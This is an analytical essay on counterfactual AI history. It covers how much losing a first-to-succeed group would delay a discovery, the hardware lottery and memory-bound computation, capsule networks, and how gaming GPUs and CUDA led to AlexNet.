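Four groups working separately on a problem might each have a 0.1 chance per year of solving it. If that chance is a constant rate, their combined rate is 0.4 per year, so the solution arrives after an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 years.

If a funder had rejected one of them at random before they began, the rate would have been 0.3 and the average wait 3.3 years, a delay of about 10 months.

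Now remove the group that in fact came first. On the day it succeeded, the other three had not solved the problem, and because their chances are constant they were no closer than when they started. They would need another 1/0.3 = 3.3 years on average. The 10-month figure is so much smaller because a group picked at random has only a one in four chance of being the one that would have come first. In the other three cases its removal makes no difference, and a quarter of 3.3 years is 10 months. For $n$ equal groups with a rate of $\lambda$ each, the two average delays are

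$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)\lambda} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{(n-1)\lambda}.$$

Questions about AlexNet or the transformer concern a group already known to have been first, so the longer delay applies. That delay is an average. Half the time the other groups would reach the same result within 2.3 years, and about one time in twenty they would need more than ten.

These figures assume that the groups are independent, which favors the view that discoveries would have happened anyway. Real groups read the same papers, use the same chips and apply to the same funders, so a change in research fashion could stop all of them at once. If the other three had relied on the winner's software, and losing it would have halved their chances, the average delay would be 6.7 years. If all three were trying the same approach and would succeed or fail together, they would count as one attempt, and the average delay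 would be 10 years.

Treating the groups as equal also understates the delay, since the winner was probably better placed than the others. If one group has a rate of 0.25 and the rest have 0.05 each, the total rate is still 0.4, but removing whichever group comes first delays the result by 5.2 years on average. Assuming a constant rate may overstate the delay. If computers get cheaper every year, a problem that was hard when the winner solved it may be much easier three years later.

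### Communities cut off from each other

Wars and closed borders sometimes create research communities that are separate, or nearly so. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The researchers compared the titles of scientific papers. Before 1914, an American paper's closest matches from Germany and its allies were about as similar to it as its closest matches from the United States. The matches from Germany and its allies became less similar in each year of the war. After the war, the gap stopped growing but did not fully close.

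The Cold War limited contact between American and Soviet mathematicians for decades. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians, it turned out, had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. But it is far from clear that American mathematics as a whole improved much when Soviet results became available. Clancy notes that the most important ideas may already have crossed the border, or that both sides may have found them independently.

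*Progression of the Inevitable* uses ancient history to argue for convergence, on the grounds that continents with little or no contact developed technologies in much the same order. If they did, that is good evidence about which inventions depend on which others, but weaker evidence about when inventions appear, because two places can follow the same order centuries apart.

Natural experiments of this kind work best if the communities started out alike and the separation only blocked information, which is rare. A war also kills scientists and moves others into weapons research, so the two sides might have diverged even if mail between them had continued. American controls on exporting AI chips to China separate the two countries' hardware much more than their ideas, since Chinese developers can read papers about American models.

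### What old machines could have done

Simple arithmetic can rule out some alternative histories. If training a network takes $C$ operations, and a machine performs $S$ operations per second but does useful work only a fraction $u$ of the time, training takes $C/(uS)$ seconds. A machine that performs $10^9$ operations per second and does useful work 30% of the time would take about 106 years to complete a run of $10^{18}$ operations. A hundred such machines could finish in about a year if they could exchange data fast enough. Multiplying the machine time by its price in that period gives the cost. The same calculation works for ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, or BlueGene/L, a supercomputer of the 2000s.

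Fogel similarly used detailed terrain maps to plan 37 canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that might have been worth building if there had been no railways. With these canals and some better roads, the estimated saving from railways on farm goods fell from 2.7% to 1.8% of national output. Critics doubted the construction costs, but Fogel calculated in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979) that doubling them would raise the saving only to 1.9%. Estimates about old computers could use the same kind of check, because the computers' prices and real speeds are often uncertain.

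A feasible substitute may still be a poor one. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, found that Fogel's canals would have been worth their cost but made up only 13% of what farming lost without railways. Canals could bring most farmland within 40 miles of cheap transport, but the railway network was much denser and ran closer to the farms. Similarly, a cluster of ordinary processors might have been able to train one good network but not to support a whole field of research.

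These calculations give the earliest date at which something was possible, but people can take much longer to do it. Potter, in another article excerpted on (Roughly) Daily, cites the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Its scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Calculations about AI are especially likely to give too early a date if they count only one successful training run with a recipe we know today, because researchers at the time would also have had to pay for the failed runs.

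### Running part of the history again

Music Lab could repeat a market eight times because songs and visitors were easy to get. A computer simulation can repeat a much larger history, but only in a simplified world. Lebow describes a simulation by Lars-Erik Cederman that tested a theory of international relations. According to the theory, states join forces against any state that becomes too strong, so a single state should rarely come to dominate. In the simulated histories, dominant states appeared regularly. This result counts against the theory, but it doesn't tell us what would have happened in Europe if a particular battle had gone the other way.

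Claims about an alternative history are easier to test in AI than in most subjects, because researchers can rebuild an old neural network and train it again. They could take one of LeCun's networks from the 1990s, keep its original data and use modern training methods. To separate the effect of the network's design from that of the training methods, they would also need to train a modern design with both the old methods and the new ones. If the old network did nearly as well as the modern one when both were trained with modern methods, its design was probably not what had held it back. Researchers can run a similar test by training an LSTM and a transformer with the same data and compute.

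For a fair comparison, the old network would need as much tuning as its successor has had, and few people have much reason to do that work. Even if someone did it, a good result would show only that the old network could have worked, because people in the 1990s would still have had to find the right training method.

A more ambitious test is to train a language model only on text from before a certain date and ask it to make a discovery that people made later. If it succeeded in many separate attempts, people could probably have worked out the idea from what had already been written. The model would have no hindsight as long as its training data contained no later text, but this is difficult to guarantee because new editions of old books can include later introductions, and archives can contain wrong dates. The question can also give away the answer. For example, asking a model trained on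 text up to 1904 whether light has the same speed for every observer reveals one of the main ideas of special relativity.

If a model trained only on text from before a cut-off date failed to make a later discovery, the failure would be hard to interpret, since there is much less old text than new and the model might simply be weak. One check would be to ask it for discoveries that several people made independently soon after the cut-off. If it couldn't find those, its failure on a harder problem would mean little. Even if the model succeeded, researchers at the time might not have made the discovery. The model is given the problem, but they would have had to think it worth years of work and find someone to pay for it.

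## How available hardware and software favour some research ideas

A researcher with a new idea for a neural network usually tries it on the chips and software the laboratory already has. If it runs slowly there, they can run fewer experiments and may drop the idea before anyone learns how good it is. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

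### Hooker's examples

Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer, the analytical engine, in 1837. He never built it, partly because he had trouble making precise enough parts. Engineers rediscovered several of its principles about a century later, when they had electronic components to implement them.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and layered networks for images by the end of the 1980s, but deep neural networks won wide acceptance only decades later. She attributes much of the delay to CPUs, which had to fetch their data through a single narrow channel to memory. People built special machines for parallel calculation, but these had no mass market and little shared software, and ordinary processors were improving so fast that a special chip could soon lose its advantage. Thinking Machines, which made a parallel computer called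 the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its military funding ran out. GPUs later made it possible to train large networks with far less hardware. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software can also favour some research ideas over others. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handle logical expressions well. Both suited symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge and rules for a program to follow, but they were cumbersome for neural networks. Hooker thinks this helped symbolic AI stay popular for so long. But symbolic AI also shaped the software, since John McCarthy created LISP in the late 1950s with symbolic AI in mind.

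Babbage's principles and neural networks were both revived, so they show that poor hardware can delay a good idea but not that it can stop one permanently. Examples of permanent loss may be missing because historians rarely hear of good ideas that nobody revived.

Hooker is concerned that chips now fit one kind of model very closely. In 2020 developing a new chip typically cost \$30–80 million and took two to three years, which made commercial sense only if the chip's intended use would last more than three years. Designers therefore concentrated on models that companies were already using. Hooker also doubted that making neural networks ever larger would lead to human-like intelligence, and compared it to building a ladder to the moon. Progress in large language models has since made that doubt less plausible, but her argument about how ideas get selected doesn't depend on it.

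### How memory limits a chip's speed

The physical reason why some ideas run faster than others is mostly the cost of moving data. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, introduced a simple way to estimate it. If a chip's peak speed is $P$ operations per second, its memory bandwidth is $\beta$ bytes per second and a program performs $I$ operations for each byte it moves, then

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(P,\ \beta \times I).$$

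A program with a low $I$ leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data. A program with a high $I$ can keep them busy.

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from its main memory, according to *All About Rooflines* in How To Scale Your Model. A program must therefore perform about 295 operations for each byte it moves to reach the chip's peak speed.

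Suppose the program multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. This takes $2 \times 4096^3$ operations, or about 137 billion. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, at two bytes per number, so it moves $6 \times 4096^2$ bytes, or about 101 million. That makes 1,365 operations per byte, far more than the 295 it needs.

Multiplying one of those matrices by a single vector, or one column of numbers, takes about 34 million operations, but the chip still has to read the whole matrix, which is 34 million bytes. At one operation per byte, the H100 can reach only 3.35 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak.

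In the best case, the first calculation takes 139 microseconds and the second takes 10. The first involves 4,096 times as much arithmetic but takes only 14 times as long, because the chip uses each number it fetches thousands of times instead of once.

Multiplying the matrix by several vectors together helps in the same way. With $b$ vectors, the number of operations per byte is

$$\frac{4096\,b}{4096 + 2b},$$

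which reaches 295 at about 345 vectors. Real programs usually fall somewhat short of these limits. H100s typically achieve 80–85% of their advertised speed even on suitable work. Programs can also sometimes beat the memory limit by keeping their weights in the small, much faster memory next to the arithmetic units.

### Which methods suit a GPU

A transformer processes all positions of its training texts in parallel, so each weight matrix is multiplied by thousands of vectors at once. An LSTM must finish one position before starting the next. If it trains on a single text, much of its work is multiplying a matrix by one vector. With 64 texts processed together and matrices 4,096 wide, this work performs about 62 operations per byte of memory traffic, enough for 21% of the H100's peak speed. Adding more texts raises this figure, but the chip must still take thousands of steps in sequence.

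Transformers lose much of this advantage when they generate text rather than train, because they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Paul Manea explains in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), the chip must fetch stored data about all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, which limits the speed of GPUs such as the H100. Companies can serve many users together so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. But every user has their own stored data, so adding users doesn't increase the amount of computation per byte fetched for that part of the work.

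Methods that skip unnecessary calculations often do badly because the available hardware runs them slowly. A method that needs a tenth of the operations but performs them at a hundredth of the speed takes ten times as long. A graph neural network, for example, passes information only between connected items, such as atoms joined by a bond. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a transformer as one in which every token connects to every other. The transformer's connections form full matrices that a GPU can multiply efficiently, while ordinary graph networks are orders of magnitude slower to train on current hardware.

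Decision trees are a poor fit for GPUs because they branch. A tree applies a series of tests to each example, and each result determines the next test, so neighbouring GPU threads soon need to do different things. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, suggest that trees would be much more common if massively parallel chips did not exist. Yet they report that combinations of many trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data. The poor fit with GPUs has not stopped people from using trees for such data, where they work well and run efficiently on other chips.

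### Capsule networks

The best-known idea that the hardware lottery may have held back is the capsule network, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2017 to recognise images. A capsule outputs several numbers, which form a vector, instead of the single number that an ordinary neuron outputs. The vector's length represents the probability that something, such as a nose, is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and angle. Each capsule predicts what the capsules in the next layer should output. Separately for each image, the network then strengthens the connections whose predictions agree, over several rounds. Ideally, this would let it recognise a nose and two eyes as a face from any viewpoint.

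While working on capsule networks at Google, Paul Barham and Michael Isard found that their operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but not on GPUs or TPUs, where the software relied on a small number of hand-tuned kernels. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), they complain that engineers keep speeding up five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore.

Barham and Isard tried compilers that generate new kernels automatically. After an hour of searching, the kernel for even an ordinary image operation could be eight times slower than it should have been. In another test, a compiler took 17 minutes to find a kernel that beat a hand-tuned one, but a complete program may need many kernels. The best solution was to build capsules from existing operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. With that much extra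 traffic, a matrix multiplication on an H100 would drop from 1,365 operations per byte to about 14, and from the chip's full speed to less than 5% of it.

These results show that studying capsule networks took unusually large computing resources, but not that the networks would have been better if they had run faster. Later work suggests that they would not. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested 121 versions on two sets of small images to see whether the capsules learned to assemble parts into wholes.

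In one capsule network with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, the connections hardly changed from image to image. On average, a capsule in the second or third layer sent its output to fewer than two different targets, and only about six of the fourth layer's 16 capsules were still active after training. Capsules also responded differently when the researchers shifted or distorted an image, although their main attraction was supposed to be that their responses would stay the same. Mitterreiter and colleagues traced the inactive capsules to gradients that became too small during training, and a faster chip would not have fixed this or the other problems.

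The best capsule model found in the literature classified 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 90% for the leading conventional networks and transformers. The conventional models had many more years of work behind them, so the gap may exaggerate the difference between the designs. Easier experiments might also have led someone to a better kind of capsule, but nobody has built one, so we can't say that a superior idea lost.

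### Moving software between chips

Capsule networks are only one example, and researchers who work on an idea may be too quick to blame hardware. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues (2023) sought a more general measure by testing whether functions from three popular programming libraries would run on both a GPU and a TPU.

For each library, they chose the 20 functions that appeared most often in a large collection of public code, plus five random functions from each tenth of the popularity ranking. After they removed duplicates and functions they couldn't test, 63 to 65 functions per library remained. They took tests from the libraries' own test suites where possible, and ran them on an Nvidia T4 and a Google TPU v3. A function counted as failing if any of its tests did not run correctly.

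| Library | Failed on GPU | Failed on TPU | Slower on TPU than GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

The last column covers only functions that worked on both chips. Among these, 81% of PyTorch functions were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Functions in JAX, which Google developed with TPUs in mind, moved easily between the two chips.

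PyTorch's 20 most common functions failed on the TPU 46% of the time, slightly more often than the whole sample. The most common cause of failure across the libraries was that nobody had written the necessary kernel. A newer GPU, the A100, had almost the same failure rates as the T4.

The slowdowns are less informative than the failures. One PyTorch function that sorts numbers took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. But these tests were very short, so delays such as compiling a program or transferring data could account for most of the time. A one-time delay hardly matters in a training run that lasts for weeks. A convolution, the main operation in many image networks, took only 1.5 times as long on the TPU. Common neural networks may therefore be much easier to move between chips than the average function, roughly as Hooker's argument predicts.

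Mince and colleagues used software from 2022 and 2023, so their percentages may be out of date. They also measured how hard it is to move existing code, not how many new ideas researchers gave up. A researcher with an unusual idea might never need the functions that failed, or might need one that no library has.

### The software lottery

Interviews give a better picture of how tools influence what researchers choose to work on. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 natural language processing researchers. Several described something close to Hooker's lottery, but with software as the main cause. One said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do".

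Before shared libraries became common, some groups spent most of their time reproducing other people's methods from scratch. PyTorch and similar tools then made that work easier, and Hugging Face made it simple to download models that others had already trained. Researchers began to use the same few models as well as the same software. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, although citing a model doesn't always mean using it.

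The interviewees also saw large benefits. New students could start useful work within weeks instead of six months, and it became easier to check other people's results. Gururaja and colleagues compare popular software to a hidden research grant, because it lets a group do projects it couldn't otherwise do. Researchers whose ideas don't fit the software don't get this help, but reviewers still expect them to match the results of researchers who do get it.

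This can keep a field using its current tools even if nobody prefers them. Several interviewees disliked Python but used it because other languages lacked good libraries for their work. Barham and Isard found the same problem at a lower level. Programmers don't use features that run badly on accelerators, and engineers have little reason to speed up features that nobody uses.

The interviews can't show whether better methods lost out as a result. All the interviewees had published at least three papers in the area, so the sample left out people who had tried something unusual and quit before publishing that many. Most of the interviewees also worked at Western institutions.

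### Changing the idea to fit the chip

Hooker's argument would be strongest if ideas and chips were both fixed, but researchers can often rework an idea until it runs well. The clearest recent example is Mamba, a language-model design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023. It belongs to a family called state-space models, which read a text in order and keep a running summary of it, much as an LSTM does. In simplified form, the summary $h_t$ after position $t$ is

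$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t,$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the input at that position.

This looks like a calculation that has to proceed one step at a time. But two steps can be merged into one of the same form:

$$h_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2).$$

A GPU can therefore merge all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. For a text of 2,048 positions, this produces the final summary in 11 rounds, and about 11 more produce all the summaries in between. An LSTM can't be computed this way because its equivalent of $a_t$ depends on the network's previous output, which isn't available until the previous step is complete.

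Gu and Dao also wrote a kernel that keeps the running summaries in the GPU's fast memory instead of sending them back and forth to main memory. In 2024 they published Mamba-2, which does most of its computation through matrix multiplication and has a core layer two to eight times as fast as the original Mamba's. To achieve this they had to restrict the multipliers $a_t$ to a simpler form. Reading a text in order thus became competitive on GPUs in a version that its inventors had designed around the chip.

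Other researchers have made similar compromises. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the transformer the winner of the GPU era and proposes an alternative based on local updates, whose computation grows in proportion to the input's length rather than the square of that length. During training, the alternative is an ordinary convolutional network, so that GPUs can run it efficiently. But this training requires the correct answer for every intermediate step, which is impossible to supply for many problems.

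Even transformers contain operations that fit the hardware badly. *LENS* (2026) replaces two of them, which rescale numbers between the matrix multiplications. These two operations make up a small share of the arithmetic, but designers may have to give them a lot of chip area to prevent delays.

Hardware also affects the proportions of a model. Nvidia advises model designers to make a model's dimensions multiples of 128, because its chips divide matrices into blocks and waste work on partly filled ones. It also recommends wide models with fewer layers over narrow models with more, as long as they are equally accurate. Like Hooker, Nvidia says that models that fit the hardware "reach wider adoption", but it presents this as a benefit.

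Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, measured how much a model's proportions can matter. To find a language model suited to Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, they tested the speed of 1,942 designs, trained 170 of them and used the results to predict which designs would combine speed with accuracy. Their chosen model ran as fast as the existing small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 19% lower. The best design for one chip may therefore be mediocre on another, even compared with closely related designs.

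### Changing the chip to fit the idea

Chips can change too. Google, for example, designed its TPU around neural networks. In 2020 Hooker listed two ways of shrinking a neural network that worked well but that chips did not yet support: removing individual weights wherever they mattered least, and storing different weights with different precision. She expected the next few generations of hardware to support both.

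Nvidia has added hardware support for more regular versions of two research ideas, sparse weights and low-precision numbers. Its H100 chip has twice its normal peak speed if the zeros among the weights follow a regular pattern, but offers no such speedup for zeros in arbitrary places. Its later Blackwell chips support a 4-bit number format in which each group of 16 values has its own scale.

These ideas also made existing commercial models cheaper, an advantage that an idea unrelated to those models would lack. Manea describes a proposal for analogue chips that would do part of a transformer's work inside the memory, so it is also meant for the leading design. An idea with no users has to show good results before anyone will pay for a chip, but it may need the chip to get those results.

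The newest chips need to perform more operations on each number they move to and from memory if their computing capacity is to be fully used. By Nvidia's figures, its GB300 can perform 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations and move 8 trillion bytes per second. That is about 940 operations for each 4-bit number moved, compared with about 590 for each 16-bit number on the H100. Methods that use each number only a few times are therefore at a greater disadvantage on the newer chip, unless a new version of the method or a different kind of memory makes up the difference.

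Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, engineers at Google DeepMind, propose in Computer Architecture Today that hardware should count as too specialised if it can't adapt to new approaches. They favour making existing accelerators more flexible over building a separate chip for every unusual idea. GPUs are a precedent, since they became useful for AI only after Nvidia made a graphics chip more programmable.

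### Whether low cost is luck or merit

An idea's fit with hardware is only partly a matter of luck, despite the phrase "hardware lottery". Seet and colleagues note that the power a logic gate consumes rises with at least the cube of its clock speed. Running a gate twice as fast therefore takes at least eight times the power, while adding a second gate only doubles it. This gave chip designers a strong physical reason to move towards parallel calculation, so methods that divide into parallel parts would have benefited even without video games.

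Moving data is also slow relative to computation on chips that weren't designed for graphics. Google's TPU v5e has to do about 240 operations per byte moved from memory to reach its peak speed, close to the H100's 295. This isn't fully independent evidence, because Google designed its chips for neural networks that were already popular. But any chip that keeps most of its data in a separate memory will have this problem to some degree.

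If one method gives better results for the same money on chips that people can build, choosing it is sensible. The losing method's disadvantage is a matter of luck only if the method was expensive because nobody had done the engineering, rather than for physical reasons. An LSTM, for example, has to wait for its previous output, which would slow it down on almost any parallel chip. The capsule networks that Barham and Isard studied, by contrast, needed extra copying that a good kernel could mostly have avoided.

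The brain is the usual counterexample, since it produces intelligence with very different hardware and methods from those used in AI. It has about 85 billion neurons, doesn't multiply large matrices and, as Hooker points out, uses about as much energy as an electric shaver. But nobody knows how to manufacture anything like it, and it would be a mistake to call a method efficient because it would run well on a machine that doesn't exist.

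Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also present the case for concentrating on one approach. If everyone improves the same kind of chip, the gains add up, and new ideas can compete on equal terms as long as they use matrix multiplication. The risk is that this approach will reach a limit before anyone has developed an alternative. That risk is a reason to keep funding unusual research, though it doesn't show that a better method already exists.

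### Has a better idea been lost?

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes the important point that the hardware lottery doesn't prove that the alternatives to transformers were better. It changed which ideas could become cheap and convenient enough to dominate research. To show that a superior idea was lost, someone would need to establish that:

- researchers already had a working version of the idea and dropped it mainly because it ran slowly;
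- it gives better results than the winner with the same data and number of operations, after similar amounts of tuning;
- the advantage continues in large models;
- engineers could have built hardware or software to run it at a competitive price.

Neural networks before 2012 are the closest example, but they were delayed, and part of the delay was due to a lack of large labelled image datasets.

No known case of a permanent loss meets all four conditions. Capsule networks fail the second, at least as built. Decision trees are better than neural networks for some purposes, but people never abandoned them. Removing weights in arbitrary places can save a great deal of arithmetic, but it shrinks a neural network rather than replacing it. Researchers successfully reworked state-space models, and designers now often combine them with parts of a transformer.

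The lack of a proven case is only moderate evidence that nothing important is missing. The third condition is very hard to test because a large training run costs too much for most researchers to try with an unpopular design. An idea that someone abandoned after a week of slow experiments may also have left no record. Small experiments can't settle the matter either. The original capsule network matched the best results on simple handwritten digits with fewer parameters than its rivals, but its advantage disappeared on harder images.

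## How graphics chips became AI chips

Neural networks became practical once researchers could buy fast parallel chips cheaply, and those chips were cheap because millions of people played video games. A series of decisions at companies and universities connects the first 3D games to AlexNet, though few of the people who made the early decisions were thinking about neural networks.

### The games market

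In the early 1990s, anyone who wanted detailed three-dimensional scenes in real time needed an expensive workstation, such as those made by Silicon Graphics. Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia in 1993 to bring that kind of graphics to games on ordinary PCs. Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021), in *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, count more than 60 companies that started up to serve this market. (All three have worked for Nvidia, so they know the history from the inside but also have a reason to put GPUs at the centre of it.)

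Nvidia's GeForce 256, released in 1999, was the first chip to both work out where the corners of each shape fall on the screen and colour the pixels in between. Placing the corners already involved matrix calculations, because the chip had to multiply each corner's coordinates by a 4×4 matrix to put it in perspective.

So many firms were competing for the same customers that one of them would almost certainly have sold cheap parallel graphics chips by the early 2000s. ATI, which AMD later bought, made chips comparable to Nvidia's. Nvidia's survival was much less certain, since most of its early rivals disappeared.

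Games mattered because they let chipmakers spread the cost of a design over a huge number of sales. In slides from 2005, Dally, then at Stanford, put the cost of developing a custom processor at \$5–10 million and reported quotes of \$6 million for one design. A \$6 million design adds \$600 to the cost of each chip if the company sells 10,000 of them, but only \$6 if it sells a million.

### From drawing triangles to CUDA

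Game developers wanted more varied effects than a hard-wired chip could produce, so Nvidia let them program the first half of the process in 2001 and the colouring of pixels in 2002. The small programs they wrote are called shaders.

Scientists soon noticed how fast the new chips were. A GeForce 6 could in theory perform 108 billion operations per second, compared with 8 billion for a CPU of the time. To use that speed, scientists had to set up their calculations as drawing tasks. They stored their numbers as the colours of an image and told the chip to draw a shape with one pixel for each number they wanted to calculate. A shader then worked out each pixel's colour from the stored numbers, and the scientists read their results from the finished image.

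Ian Buck, a doctoral student at Stanford, thought that programming graphics chips for other work more or less required a PhD in computer graphics, according to Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview* with him. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) presented an alternative. Brook extended the programming language C with streams, which are collections of items that all need the same work, and its compiler translated them into graphics operations. Buck and his colleagues had originally developed Brook for Merrimac, a scientific supercomputer that Stanford was designing with US government money, so the idea behind the software did not depend on games, although the cheap hardware did.

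Buck joined Nvidia in 2004 or 2005 (accounts differ) and began CUDA with one other engineer. William Dally, who led the Merrimac project, had been advising Nvidia on its next chip since 2003. That chip and CUDA both came out in 2006. Programmers could now write something close to ordinary C and use the chip's memory much more freely than Brook had allowed.

Buck recalls AI as one of several fields that stood to gain from faster PCs. Huang hoped to sell to scientists who simulated the weather or searched for oil. For some years CUDA looked like a poor investment, and a more cautious company might well have cut it. According to Understanding AI, downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Nvidia's share price had dropped 70% by the end of 2008, a year when the financial crisis hit most shares, and board members worried about a hostile takeover.

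AMD would then have been the most likely to fill the gap. It adopted Brook for its own GPUs. According to the IEEE Computer Society, it also supported PeakStream, a start-up with a rival way to program them, before other demands distracted it. Apple proposed OpenCL, which became an open standard for programming GPUs in 2008. Even without CUDA, researchers would probably have had some way to program GPUs by 2010, though perhaps not as good a one. Nvidia wrote libraries of ready-made mathematical operations and paid universities to teach CUDA. Its chief scientist, David Kirk, helped create a course at the University of Illinois that led to a standard textbook.

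### Neural networks on graphics cards before AlexNet

The first neural networks on GPUs came before CUDA. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung, two researchers in South Korea, used an ATI card to run a network that found text in images, about 20 times as fast as on a CPU. Two years later Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard at Microsoft used shaders to train convolutional networks to read handwriting.

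The Microsoft team rearranged each convolution into one large matrix multiplication. This made their program 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on a CPU and 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast on a GPU. Most of the speedup came from better software and was available on a CPU too.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn the structure of unlabelled data one layer at a time. Theirs had about 100 million parameters, compared with between 1.6 and 3.8 million in four earlier ones they looked up. Using a GPU cut the training time from several weeks to around a day.

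In the same year, Geoffrey Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network for speech recognition. Hinton then wrote to Nvidia that he had just told a thousand researchers to buy its cards, and asked for a free one. Nvidia refused. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained an ordinary network on a graphics card and set a record-low error rate of 0.35% on a standard collection of handwritten digits. In 2011, their convolutional networks won a contest for recognising traffic signs.

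Five groups in four countries put neural networks on GPUs within about six years. They did not all work independently, since Raina and colleagues cite the Microsoft paper. But two of the groups did not use CUDA, and one of those two did not use Nvidia chips, so the move to GPUs seems to have depended much less on any one person or company than Nvidia's decision to keep funding CUDA did.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

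ImageNet had no close rival. Fei-Fei Li's previous dataset contained 9,000 images in 101 categories, while ImageNet had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Li took the categories from WordNet, a large database of English words, and paid for three people to look at each picture.

The dataset attracted little attention in 2009, when a major conference accepted it only as a poster. Li then set up an annual contest using a smaller version of the dataset, with 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, but results barely improved between the two years, and fewer teams entered the second time. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard.

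Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the 2012 ImageNet competition with a neural network called AlexNet. It was too big for the memory of one GTX 580 gaming card, so they split it between two. Training took five to six days according to their paper, but two weeks according to Dally and colleagues.

Dally and colleagues argue that fast hardware was the last missing ingredient, because the algorithms dated from the 1980s and large datasets, including ImageNet, were available by 2005. But Li began ImageNet in 2007 and published it in 2009, so a researcher with a much faster chip in 2005 would still have lacked its images.

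Data was less of an obstacle in speech recognition, where Hinton's group got its 2009 result without ImageNet. If Li had given up on ImageNet, neural networks might have convinced speech researchers first. Vision researchers would probably have taken longer to accept them, because they had no other public test on which a large network could outperform other methods so clearly.

### Earlier machines built for AI

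Engineers built computers for AI long before CUDA, but most of the early ones were for symbolic AI. In the 1980s, companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines, which were workstations with processors designed to run programs in Lisp. The market collapsed around 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers could run Lisp fast enough. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of American government funding for AI, praises the machines' software tools but not the AI programs of the period. Lisp machines would not have helped neural networks much even if they had survived, because neither their processors nor their software was designed for large matrix multiplications.

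Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, tried to build parallel computers for logical reasoning. It contributed to Japan's computer industry, but most Western assessments call it a failure or at least a poor investment. Its main effect on American AI may have been political. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used the threat of Japanese competition to persuade Congress to fund the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about \$1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

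One of the programme's aims was to scale up expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA wanted systems that had 30,000 rules and applied 12,000 per second. The faster computers arrived, but nobody could write and organise that much knowledge. Producing the 475 rules in MYCIN, an early medical system, had taken 20 person-years, and at that rate 30,000 would take more than 1,200 person-years. Expert systems also had trouble with raw images and sound.

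This failure is hard to blame on bad luck. *ARPA and SCI* argues that different managers would have run into the same limits, and Roland and Shiman somewhat reluctantly reach a similar view. But some of the money produced useful results. One planning system saved the military a great deal in the first Gulf War. MOSIS, a subsidised service that made experimental chips for researchers, also helped produce Jim Clark's Geometry Engine, the graphics chip behind Silicon Graphics. Public money therefore contributed to the workstations that inspired Nvidia's founders.

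The Connection Machine, which the programme also supported, was more promising for neural networks. Danny Hillis designed it at MIT with up to 65,536 very simple processors, each handling one bit at a time. In 1987, Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg used one to train a network with backpropagation. But a large machine cost millions of dollars, which few customers outside government could afford, and clusters of ordinary microprocessors became a cheaper way to get the same speed.

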